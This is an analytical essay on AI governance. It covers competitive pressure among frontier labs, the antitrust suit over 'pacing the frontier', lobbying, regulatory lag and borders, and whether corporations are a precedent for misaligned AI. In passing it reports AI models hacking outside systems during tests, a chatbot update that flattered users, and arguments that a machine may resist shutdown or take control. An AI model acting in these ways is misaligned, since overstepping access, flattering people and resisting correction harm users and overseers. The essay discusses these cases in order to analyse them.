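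Their argument mostly concerns companies that use AI in a particular industry, which often already has a regulator. They worry less about the race to develop more powerful models, which was the race that worried people inside the leading companies in 2026. They also doubt that countries will compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, as with nuclear power. That reasoning is less convincing for software agents that can attack computers anywhere.

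### A race that its own runners want to slow

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In his September 12 essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

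On September 18, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies had made an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides by itself to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the alleged restraint consisted of "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier, so part of the dispute is whether statements of support amount to an agreement.

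If competition causes the problem, antitrust law makes it harder to solve by forbidding competitors to agree on a solution. Amodei had foreseen this obstacle and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports.

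Other industries have met the same obstacle. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, although the engineers claimed that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices to cut exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. An agreement between rivals to go slowly can therefore protect the public or harm it, and a court may struggle to tell which. Governments usually solve this problem by imposing the same rule on everyone. The plaintiffs accept this solution, and don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

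By December the government had imposed no such rule. President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. At the end of September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A steamboat inspector could withhold a licence, but nobody has comparable power over a company that ignores the accord, so the remedy Narayanan and Kapoor describe remains untried in this race.

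### What Anthropic's delay cost

On November 30 Anthropic announced that, without waiting for its rivals, it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its trained parameters from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

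If competition left companies no choice, this delay would not have happened. But it may have been a small sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that research continues during the delay. If most progress comes from that research, a company loses little of its lead by going six weeks without a pretraining run.

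Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

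These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they measure time rather than safety. Six weeks of better security could prevent a model's theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two for alignment research, and none of these measures comes close.

The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the announcement, and they may have thought, like the forecasters, that little had changed. They may also have seen an advantage, since a company in the lead loses less from a general slowdown than those trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving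 a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that caution can benefit a company through a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract employees and customers, and rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. The model can represent this as a discount on safety. If every dollar spent on safety brought back 50 cents in business, a firm that pays for a fifth of the $10 billion damage would spend $139 million on safety instead of $69 million, and the chance of an accident would fall from 5% to 2.5%. That is still higher than the 1% chance when a firm pays for all the damage and gets no discount. Amodei also accepts that the race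 to the bottom is "very real" and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Does it matter that developers are in danger too?

A factory owner can avoid the factory's pollution by living upwind, but the people who build AI could not escape a catastrophe that killed everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei proposes slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Since AI developers share the danger, one might expect them to be more careful than polluters.

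In the model, the risk to executives' own lives makes surprisingly little difference. If the 1,000 most senior people at the firm worth $50 billion each value their own life at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the firm stands to lose another $10 billion. It then spends $409 million on safety instead of $391 million, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.2% to 0.17%. If the firm valued all eight billion people's lives at $10 million each, it would aim for a chance of about one in 800 million. Under the formula, that would cost $1.8 billion, but the formula can't hold at such low probabilities, because nobody knows how to make an AI system that safe at any price.

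Executives might value their own lives far more highly than regulators do, but their restraint protects them only if it prevents the catastrophe. A developer who believes a rival will go ahead anyway may conclude that by stopping, the company would lose its business and barely reduce the danger. Everyone in the industry could then want a general slowdown but be unwilling to go first, much as the employees' statement describes. Carbon dioxide presents a similar problem, since coal company owners live on the same warming planet as everyone else.

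People have also taken great risks with their own lives for money. In April 1865 the captain and part-owner of the steamboat Sultana accepted a quick patch on a damaged boiler. He then took on about 2,000 passengers for a fee per person, more than five times the legal limit. The boilers exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, including him.

Developers also have personal reasons to hurry. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A polluter rarely has a reason like this to increase output. How someone weighs such hopes against the danger depends heavily on how likely they think the danger is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible. Lifland, who would face the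 same danger, believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and wants a pause as soon as possible.

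## Is AI weakly regulated for the same reasons as other industries?

A government can end a race to the bottom by holding every company to the same rule, but governments have often acted late or weakly. Most of the reasons, well known from older industries, also apply to AI companies. General-purpose AI also has features that may make it harder to regulate than cars or cigarettes were.

### Rules that arrive late

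The pacing problem is the lag between a technology's development and the rules that govern it. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not order federal safety standards for cars until 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

The European Union moved much faster on AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for a model that could perform many tasks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, as Kolt (2024) recounts in the *Washington University Law Review*. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the rest of the act.

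The Act became law in 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due on August 2, 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment also gave companies until August 2, 2028 to meet the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect within about four months, so the EU can act quickly against a narrow harm that almost everyone condemns.

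The AI Act's high-risk rules will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposal to enforcement. That is a small fraction of the 58 years between the Model T and federal safety standards. But a car of 1966 was still the same kind of machine as a Model T, whereas the AI Act's first draft was out of date before it became law. Slow lawmaking weakens regulation in both industries, but the same delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly.

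### Lobbying and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it should restrain. Critch and Russell give the example of oil and tobacco companies, which interfered with regulators and made their industries very hard to restrain, let alone shut down. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009. In the meantime, tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the danger. Critch and Russell expect that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, "but potentially much more quickly", if AI systems think and act faster than people.

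AI companies' spending on lobbying is growing fast from a low base. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. These sums are modest by the standards of older industries. American makers of drugs and health products spend more than $300 million a year on federal lobbying, about ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend in a year at their latest rate.

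Election spending is larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024, building up a large fund, attacking candidates who favoured strict rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. The AI industry gained political influence quickly, within four years of ChatGPT's release, but it did so through wealthy donors and the cryptocurrency industry's strategy, and the speed of AI systems had little to do with it.

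AI industry donors also funded opposing sides. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival super PAC networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

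By the autumn, the industry's support had become a liability for some candidates. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

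The industry's influence on the White House is harder to judge. Campaign Legal Center says the industry's donations to President Trump's inauguration brought clear returns in policy. The administration has been friendly to the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In September, six companies signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. But an administration that wants growth and a lead over China might have chosen this policy without any donations.

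AI also differs from tobacco in that some companies admit the danger. Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product killed people, whereas Anthropic, Basu reports, warned in its prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such admissions make denial harder to sustain, but AI companies can still influence what regulators know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares AI companies' close ties to academic research with the tobacco industry's, and warns that calls for more evidence can be used to delay regulation.

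A company that asks for regulation may also be seeking an advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of this. Compulsory audits would be a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic. But they might also make AI safer, so they could be good rules even if the accusation is true.

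### Cars, social media and chatbots

Regulators find it hardest to act when nobody can say who caused a harm. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Small amounts can slowly damage people's mental health, but no single meal makes anyone noticeably ill, so a consumer can't identify the source. Regulators dealt with this by testing food and requiring shops to keep records.

This difficulty is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between self-driving cars and social media. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits, and the following year Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. Several regulators shared oversight of self-driving cars, and their rules were fairly light, but companies always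 needed a licence that regulators could take away.

Social media companies had no such licence, and harm is harder to trace to them because a depressed teenager has usually also had trouble at school or at home. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely even more on recommendation algorithms. Road safety standards and public expectations also had a century longer to develop.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. For general-purpose models, which comparison fits depends on the harm. When Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic could tell from its own records which model had done what, much as investigators can with a car. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, there is a transcript, but a court still has to decide whether the conversation changed what the person did. If thousands of companies build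 products on one model, a victim may not know whether to blame the model's developer or the company that adapted it. If an open-weight model runs on a private computer, there may be no record.

General-purpose AI is as hard to trace as social media in some cases and easier in others. No US federal agency licenses frontier models, just as none licenses social media platforms.

### Rules that stop at borders

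In the 1960s and 1970s, tall chimneys kept the air around British power stations cleaner by carrying the sulphur further away. Some of it fell on Scandinavia as acid rain and killed fish in lakes. Norway and Sweden had no authority over British power stations, and in 1985 Britain refused to join the first European agreement to cut sulphur emissions.

AI crosses borders even more easily. Critch and Russell warn that rules which only some places adopt may just "determine where harmful algorithms operate". The warning applies less to training a frontier model, which requires an enormous data centre that is hard to move or hide. But once a company has trained a model, people can use it from almost anywhere. The EU partly solves this by applying its AI Act to any company that sells AI there, as it does with its rules on cars and chemicals. That gives the EU no control over a model that its developer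 keeps out of Europe, even if the model's mistakes affect Europeans.

Britain has put international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that shared principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The United States may be a difficult partner, since Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

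State borders cause the same problem within the United States. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that in late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and states had written their own. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AI companies complain that following fifty sets of rules would be costly. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but a president can't do so alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado's law has since become the test case.

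A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call also reports that one safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and the patchwork of state laws is expected to survive, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), though a federal standard is now possible.

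Pre-emption doesn't always favor industry. The federal car safety law of 1966 also overrode differing state standards, but it replaced them with national ones. The effect on AI regulation depends largely on whether Congress replaces the state laws with something at least as strong.

### Regulators without enough experts

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill. Oil companies had moved into much deeper water over the previous two decades. A presidential commission later found that the agency overseeing them lacked the money, training and technical knowledge to keep up.

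Governments have an even more severe shortage of experts in AI than in other industries, because a few private companies do much of the leading research and a civil service can rarely match their pay. Yet this is a familiar problem that money can reduce. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has hired more than 100 technical staff and tests frontier models before release. The institute's weakness is that it has no legal power to make developers cooperate with its tests.

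### Does sector law already cover the dangerous uses?

AI is regulated even without a general AI law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. They think people who call AI regulation a "wild west" are looking only for rules about models.

In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas develops this argument by comparing AI with ordinary software. Nobody regulates software as a whole, because a student's tic-tac-toe game has little in common with a reactor's control system. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees software in nuclear plants, the Federal Aviation Administration in aircraft, and the FDA in medical devices. Arkoudas thinks a single "FDA for algorithms" would be completely impractical. He argues that the law should address particular harms rather than the technology, just as it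 punishes stabbings without banning knives. He adds that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI.

This argument works well for AI in aircraft, where the regulator already tests whatever controls the plane, but less well where existing rules don't clearly cover a tool. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although the FDA had not reviewed it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

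Sector law also offers little protection against a model that causes harm before anyone puts it to use. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests weren't flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, so no sector regulator had a reason to inspect the tests beforehand. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody at Anthropic had intended the break-ins. Unlike with most knives, governments license explosives and restrict dangerous germs before anyone misuses them, because waiting for a crime would allow too much harm. The dispute is about whether the most capable models are more like knives or explosives.

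### What might be different about AI

Three features of general-purpose AI could weaken regulation even if governments had plenty of time, money and independence.

Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, so regulators can't easily write rules for dangers that developers haven't discovered. Kolt describes a model that went from failing at logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy simply because it was trained for longer.

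Drugs offer a parallel to AI. Chemists can't reliably predict a drug's side effects from its structure, so the FDA requires trials on gradually larger groups of people and watches for problems after approval. Even so, the painkiller Vioxx was sold for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 for raising the risk of heart attacks. The parallel is incomplete because the FDA approves a drug for a stated illness at a stated dose, while a general-purpose model has no such limits. People can also give a model new abilities after release by connecting it to other software. Nuclear power is a poorer comparison, since engineers know the physics of a reactor well enough to calculate most of what could go wrong.

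The same model may help a bank assess loans, a hospital summarise records and a student write essays. Each regulator sees only its own sector's part, but a flaw in the model could affect all these sectors at once. Kolt identifies this gap in the American and European proposals of the time, though the EU has since adopted duties for the developers of such models.

Finance has faced a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance company AIG sold banks around the world protection against bad debts. State regulators supervised its insurance businesses, while a small federal agency that specialised in savings banks supervised the group as a whole. No regulator saw the full danger, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescuing AIG. Congress then created a council of financial regulators to look for risks that cross the boundaries between them. Drugs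 and nuclear power are less useful comparisons, because a drug treats particular illnesses and a nuclear plant mainly produces electricity.

Regulators learn about frontier models mostly from the companies that build them. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A regulator that relied on the executives' account might never have heard of those warnings.

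This kind of dependence is common in all three older industries. Drug companies run their own trials, and banks calculate many of their own risks. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about its accident, even though the accident was highly visible. But the older regulators have the power to check what companies tell them. The FDA can inspect trial sites and reanalyse the data, bank examiners can demand to see a bank's books, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission some comparable powers, including the right to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Access alone may be less useful for AI than for a nuclear plant, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its inner workings.

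## Are corporations a precedent for misaligned AI?

Companies build AI systems, but some writers argue that a company is itself a kind of misaligned AI. If so, societies have lived with the problem for centuries and know something about how it turns out. The argument has five steps:

1. A corporation pursues a simple target, usually profit.
2. It can do things that no single person could do.
3. It damages whatever the target leaves out, such as clean air.
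4. A misaligned AI would also be a very capable system whose target leaves out things people care about.
5. It would therefore do the same kind of damage, so the danger is already here and already familiar.

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, made an early comparison between corporations and AI. He thought there was very little risk of robots taking over the world, but pointed out that people already share it with corporations, which he considered artificial agents, and need to make them behave responsibly. Later writers have used the same comparison to reach opposite conclusions.

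### Russell fears the AI, Chiang the corporation

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who co-wrote *TASRA*, applies the argument to pollution. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told a Financial Times columnist, whose article the NZ Herald republished. In his view, society gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising profit. He calls the industry a machine with human components that has outwitted the rest of the human race.

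Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treats the oil industry as a mild preview of misaligned AI. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for a board game, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere, people can't list everything they care about, and a more capable machine does more damage by pursuing an incomplete list. The machine may also act early to stop anyone from interfering. Russell fears that a failure of this kind could end in human extinction.

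Russell would change the objectives of both corporations and AI. According to World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he thinks it silly to blame corporations for maximising profit because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". For AI, he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of leaving the owner 10 worse off. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop a bad one, letting the owner decide is worth 6 on average. An uncertain machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, which a machine with a fixed objective lacks. This reason weakens if the owner often misjudges plans, and Russell accepts that human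 irrationality is a hard problem for his proposal.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) draws a different lesson. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He compares this AI to a technology startup, which tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He thinks the AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, he argues, because markets reward managers for replacing their own judgement with whatever sells. He concludes that technologists have imagined AI in their own image, and he worries far more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. In a later interview, quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker,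 Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts the resemblance, since both systems pursue a narrow goal relentlessly, but denies that it counts against the fear of AI. He argues that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible. He also disputes Chiang's history, arguing that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

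Alexander is right that Musk's fear could be correct even if it came from his own business habits. Chiang also argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine a harmless mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. But a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems might still try to take everyone else's computers, because more computing power would help it prove more theorems.

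Insight would not necessarily make an AI safe either. Alexander notes that Facebook's employees know people value time with friends away from a screen, but that the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI could likewise understand human values and still pursue something else. Chiang's complaint about corporate power doesn't depend on his view of AI, and a person can share both his worry and Russell's. Russell himself said in February 2026 that regulation had not yet restrained the AI companies (Fortune, 2026).

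### How a target parts from what people want

People often want something that is hard to measure, so they choose a measurable target to stand in for it. At first, improving the target usually improves the real thing too. Suppose raising a target by x units brings people 10x units of benefit, which the target measures, and x² units of harm, which it doesn't. The net gain is 10x − x². A system that can raise the target by only 3 units produces a net gain of 21, and one that can raise it by 5 produces 25, the maximum. At 10 the net gain is zero, and at 20 people are 200 units worse off. But the target keeps improving all the way, so a system that optimizes only the target will raise it as far as it can.

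The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same flawed target can be useful in a weak system and disastrous in a strong one. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* offers a more optimistic version of the analogy, calling corporations sociopaths that have done great damage, but also "a great force for good". Both descriptions could be true of a system that has not yet optimized very hard for its flawed target.

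An oil company's target is profit, which includes the value of fuel for heating homes and moving goods but leaves out the harm from warming, an externality. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told the company's executives that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. Exxon paid for serious climate research for several years, then cut it back, and later funded groups that disputed the science. People at the company understood the harm, but their knowledge did not change what it was trying to maximise. By casting doubt on the science, oil companies also helped to delay carbon taxes and other rules that would have made them pay for the harm.

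But Russell's claim that the industry outwitted humanity leaves out the customers. Many voters wanted cheap petrol and punished politicians who taxed it. Part of the damage came from people's own choices, even if the companies encouraged those choices.

Facebook's news feed shows the same mechanism in an AI system. The company wanted to show people posts that mattered to them, and its software estimated this partly from their reactions. From 2017 the ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", and an angry face counted as much as a heart. In 2019 Facebook's researchers found that posts that drew angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. When the company eventually cut the weight of an angry face to zero, people saw less misinformation and apparently used Facebook as much as before.

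Russell (2019) goes further, arguing that such algorithms get more clicks by manipulating what people want, and that the results have been disastrous for democracy. A learning system could gain from making its users more predictable. But the evidence that feeds have promoted angry posts is much stronger than the evidence that they have changed people's preferences on a large scale.

Facebook could correct this mistake by changing one number. A chatbot is harder to correct because training it on a bad target affects the whole model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and praised their bad ideas. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days.

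### What holds a corporation back

Corporations and AI may share this flaw but differ in how effectively they can pursue their targets. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But if Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire the strongest player available. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

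Adding people helps little when they can't divide up the work. Suppose people's ideas for solving a problem have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a company uses the best one. The best idea then averages 131 with 10 people, 150 with 100, 165 with 1,000, and only 197 with a million.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that the company can recognise the best idea. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators thought was a mistake, and it won the game. A committee of Go experts would probably have rejected that move if a colleague had suggested it.

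Corporations are also slow. AISafety.info, an introductory website, notes that no number of people working together could write an operating system in a minute. A large company does a lot of work in a day, but a single decision may take weeks because people have to read a proposal, meet and approve it. This delay helps keep companies under control because it gives regulators, who are also slow, some chance of keeping up.

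A company also cannot copy its best engineer or redesign its employees' brains, but an AI might do the equivalent by running more copies of itself and improving its own algorithms. Yudkowsky adds that very fast thinking could turn one AI project's two-month lead over the next into an overwhelming one.

He also gives reasons why companies don't pursue profit by every available means. A manager may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged it would bear the risk. Tobacco companies behaved terribly towards outsiders, but their staff would still have balked at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Every company also faces competitors, governments and customers who are about as clever as its own people and think at the same speed.

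Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* adds that outsiders can often see a company's mistakes. Share prices sometimes jump when a company fires a chief executive whose errors investors had recognised for years. By contrast, an ordinary player can't find errors in the moves of a modern chess program. The article concludes that corporations are not superintelligences and therefore don't pose an equal threat.

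One commenter on that article objected that a system can become a safety problem without being better than people at everything. This is a fair criticism, since ROME caused trouble while being much worse than its engineers at many things. The commenter also found it more useful to picture an AI as an idealised corporation than as an idealised human, and thought that many solutions for one could help with the other.

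Yudkowsky compares corporations with a hypothetical machine that can redesign itself and whose goal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. He shows that we could learn little from the record of corporations about how such a machine would behave. His argument doesn't settle whether anyone will build something like it.

### Does the argument for AI catastrophe prove too much?

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace used the analogy between corporations and AI to challenge the standard argument for AI catastrophe. That argument is roughly as follows. People will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, and those goals will probably differ from human goals in ways that would be disastrous if achieved. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, suddenly or by gradually gathering power, so the future will probably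 be very bad.

Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that most of the argument still works. Corporations pursue goals, outperform individuals, and seek money and influence. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want. By the same reasoning, they should have destroyed humanity already or be about to. They do cause serious harm, but few people consider them a threat to human survival. An argument that leads to a false conclusion about corporations must be missing something when people apply it to AI.

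The obvious defence of the argument is that corporations consist of people, aren't clever enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently. Grace replies that the argument must then state the conditions corporations fail to meet, so that everyone can check whether AI meets them.

Defenders of the argument can add the missing condition that the danger comes from systems that eventually become stronger than all of humanity, including its governments. No corporation has ever been close to that. On this version, corporations reach a limit because they depend on people, who think slowly and coordinate badly, whereas developers keep making AI more capable. AI would pass the point in the earlier arithmetic where pursuing a target starts to do more harm than good, which corporations have not reached.

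This answers the objection, but the case now depends on a forecast that AI systems will keep improving faster than people, even with help from other AI, learn to control them. Grace doubts this for two reasons. She argues that an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap, and that an AI trying to increase Amazon's market share within the law might never find that killing everyone was its best strategy. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no way to show that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

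The record of human organisations is also less comforting than Grace's example suggests. The most powerful ones are governments, and they have built nuclear arsenals that came close to use more than once. One corporation, the East India Company, conquered much of India from 1757 and had an army of around 200,000 men by the early 1800s. It went on collecting taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. Britain took away its power to rule only in 1858, after a large rebellion. Modern companies have behaved better partly because they operate under states much stronger than they are. Their example is reassuring about AI only if something stronger than the AI remains in charge of it.

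### When companies run on AI

These comparisons assume that a corporation consists of people and that an AI is a single machine, but both assumptions are becoming less accurate. Developers now run AI agents in large teams that divide work much as departments do, and companies are handing some management tasks to software. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) already discussed automating corporations themselves.

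A team of AI agents still acts faster than a company, but the gap narrows each time the company lets an AI make a decision that used to wait for a manager. A firm that still requires people to approve large payments remains slow in that respect, which is one reason to keep the requirement.

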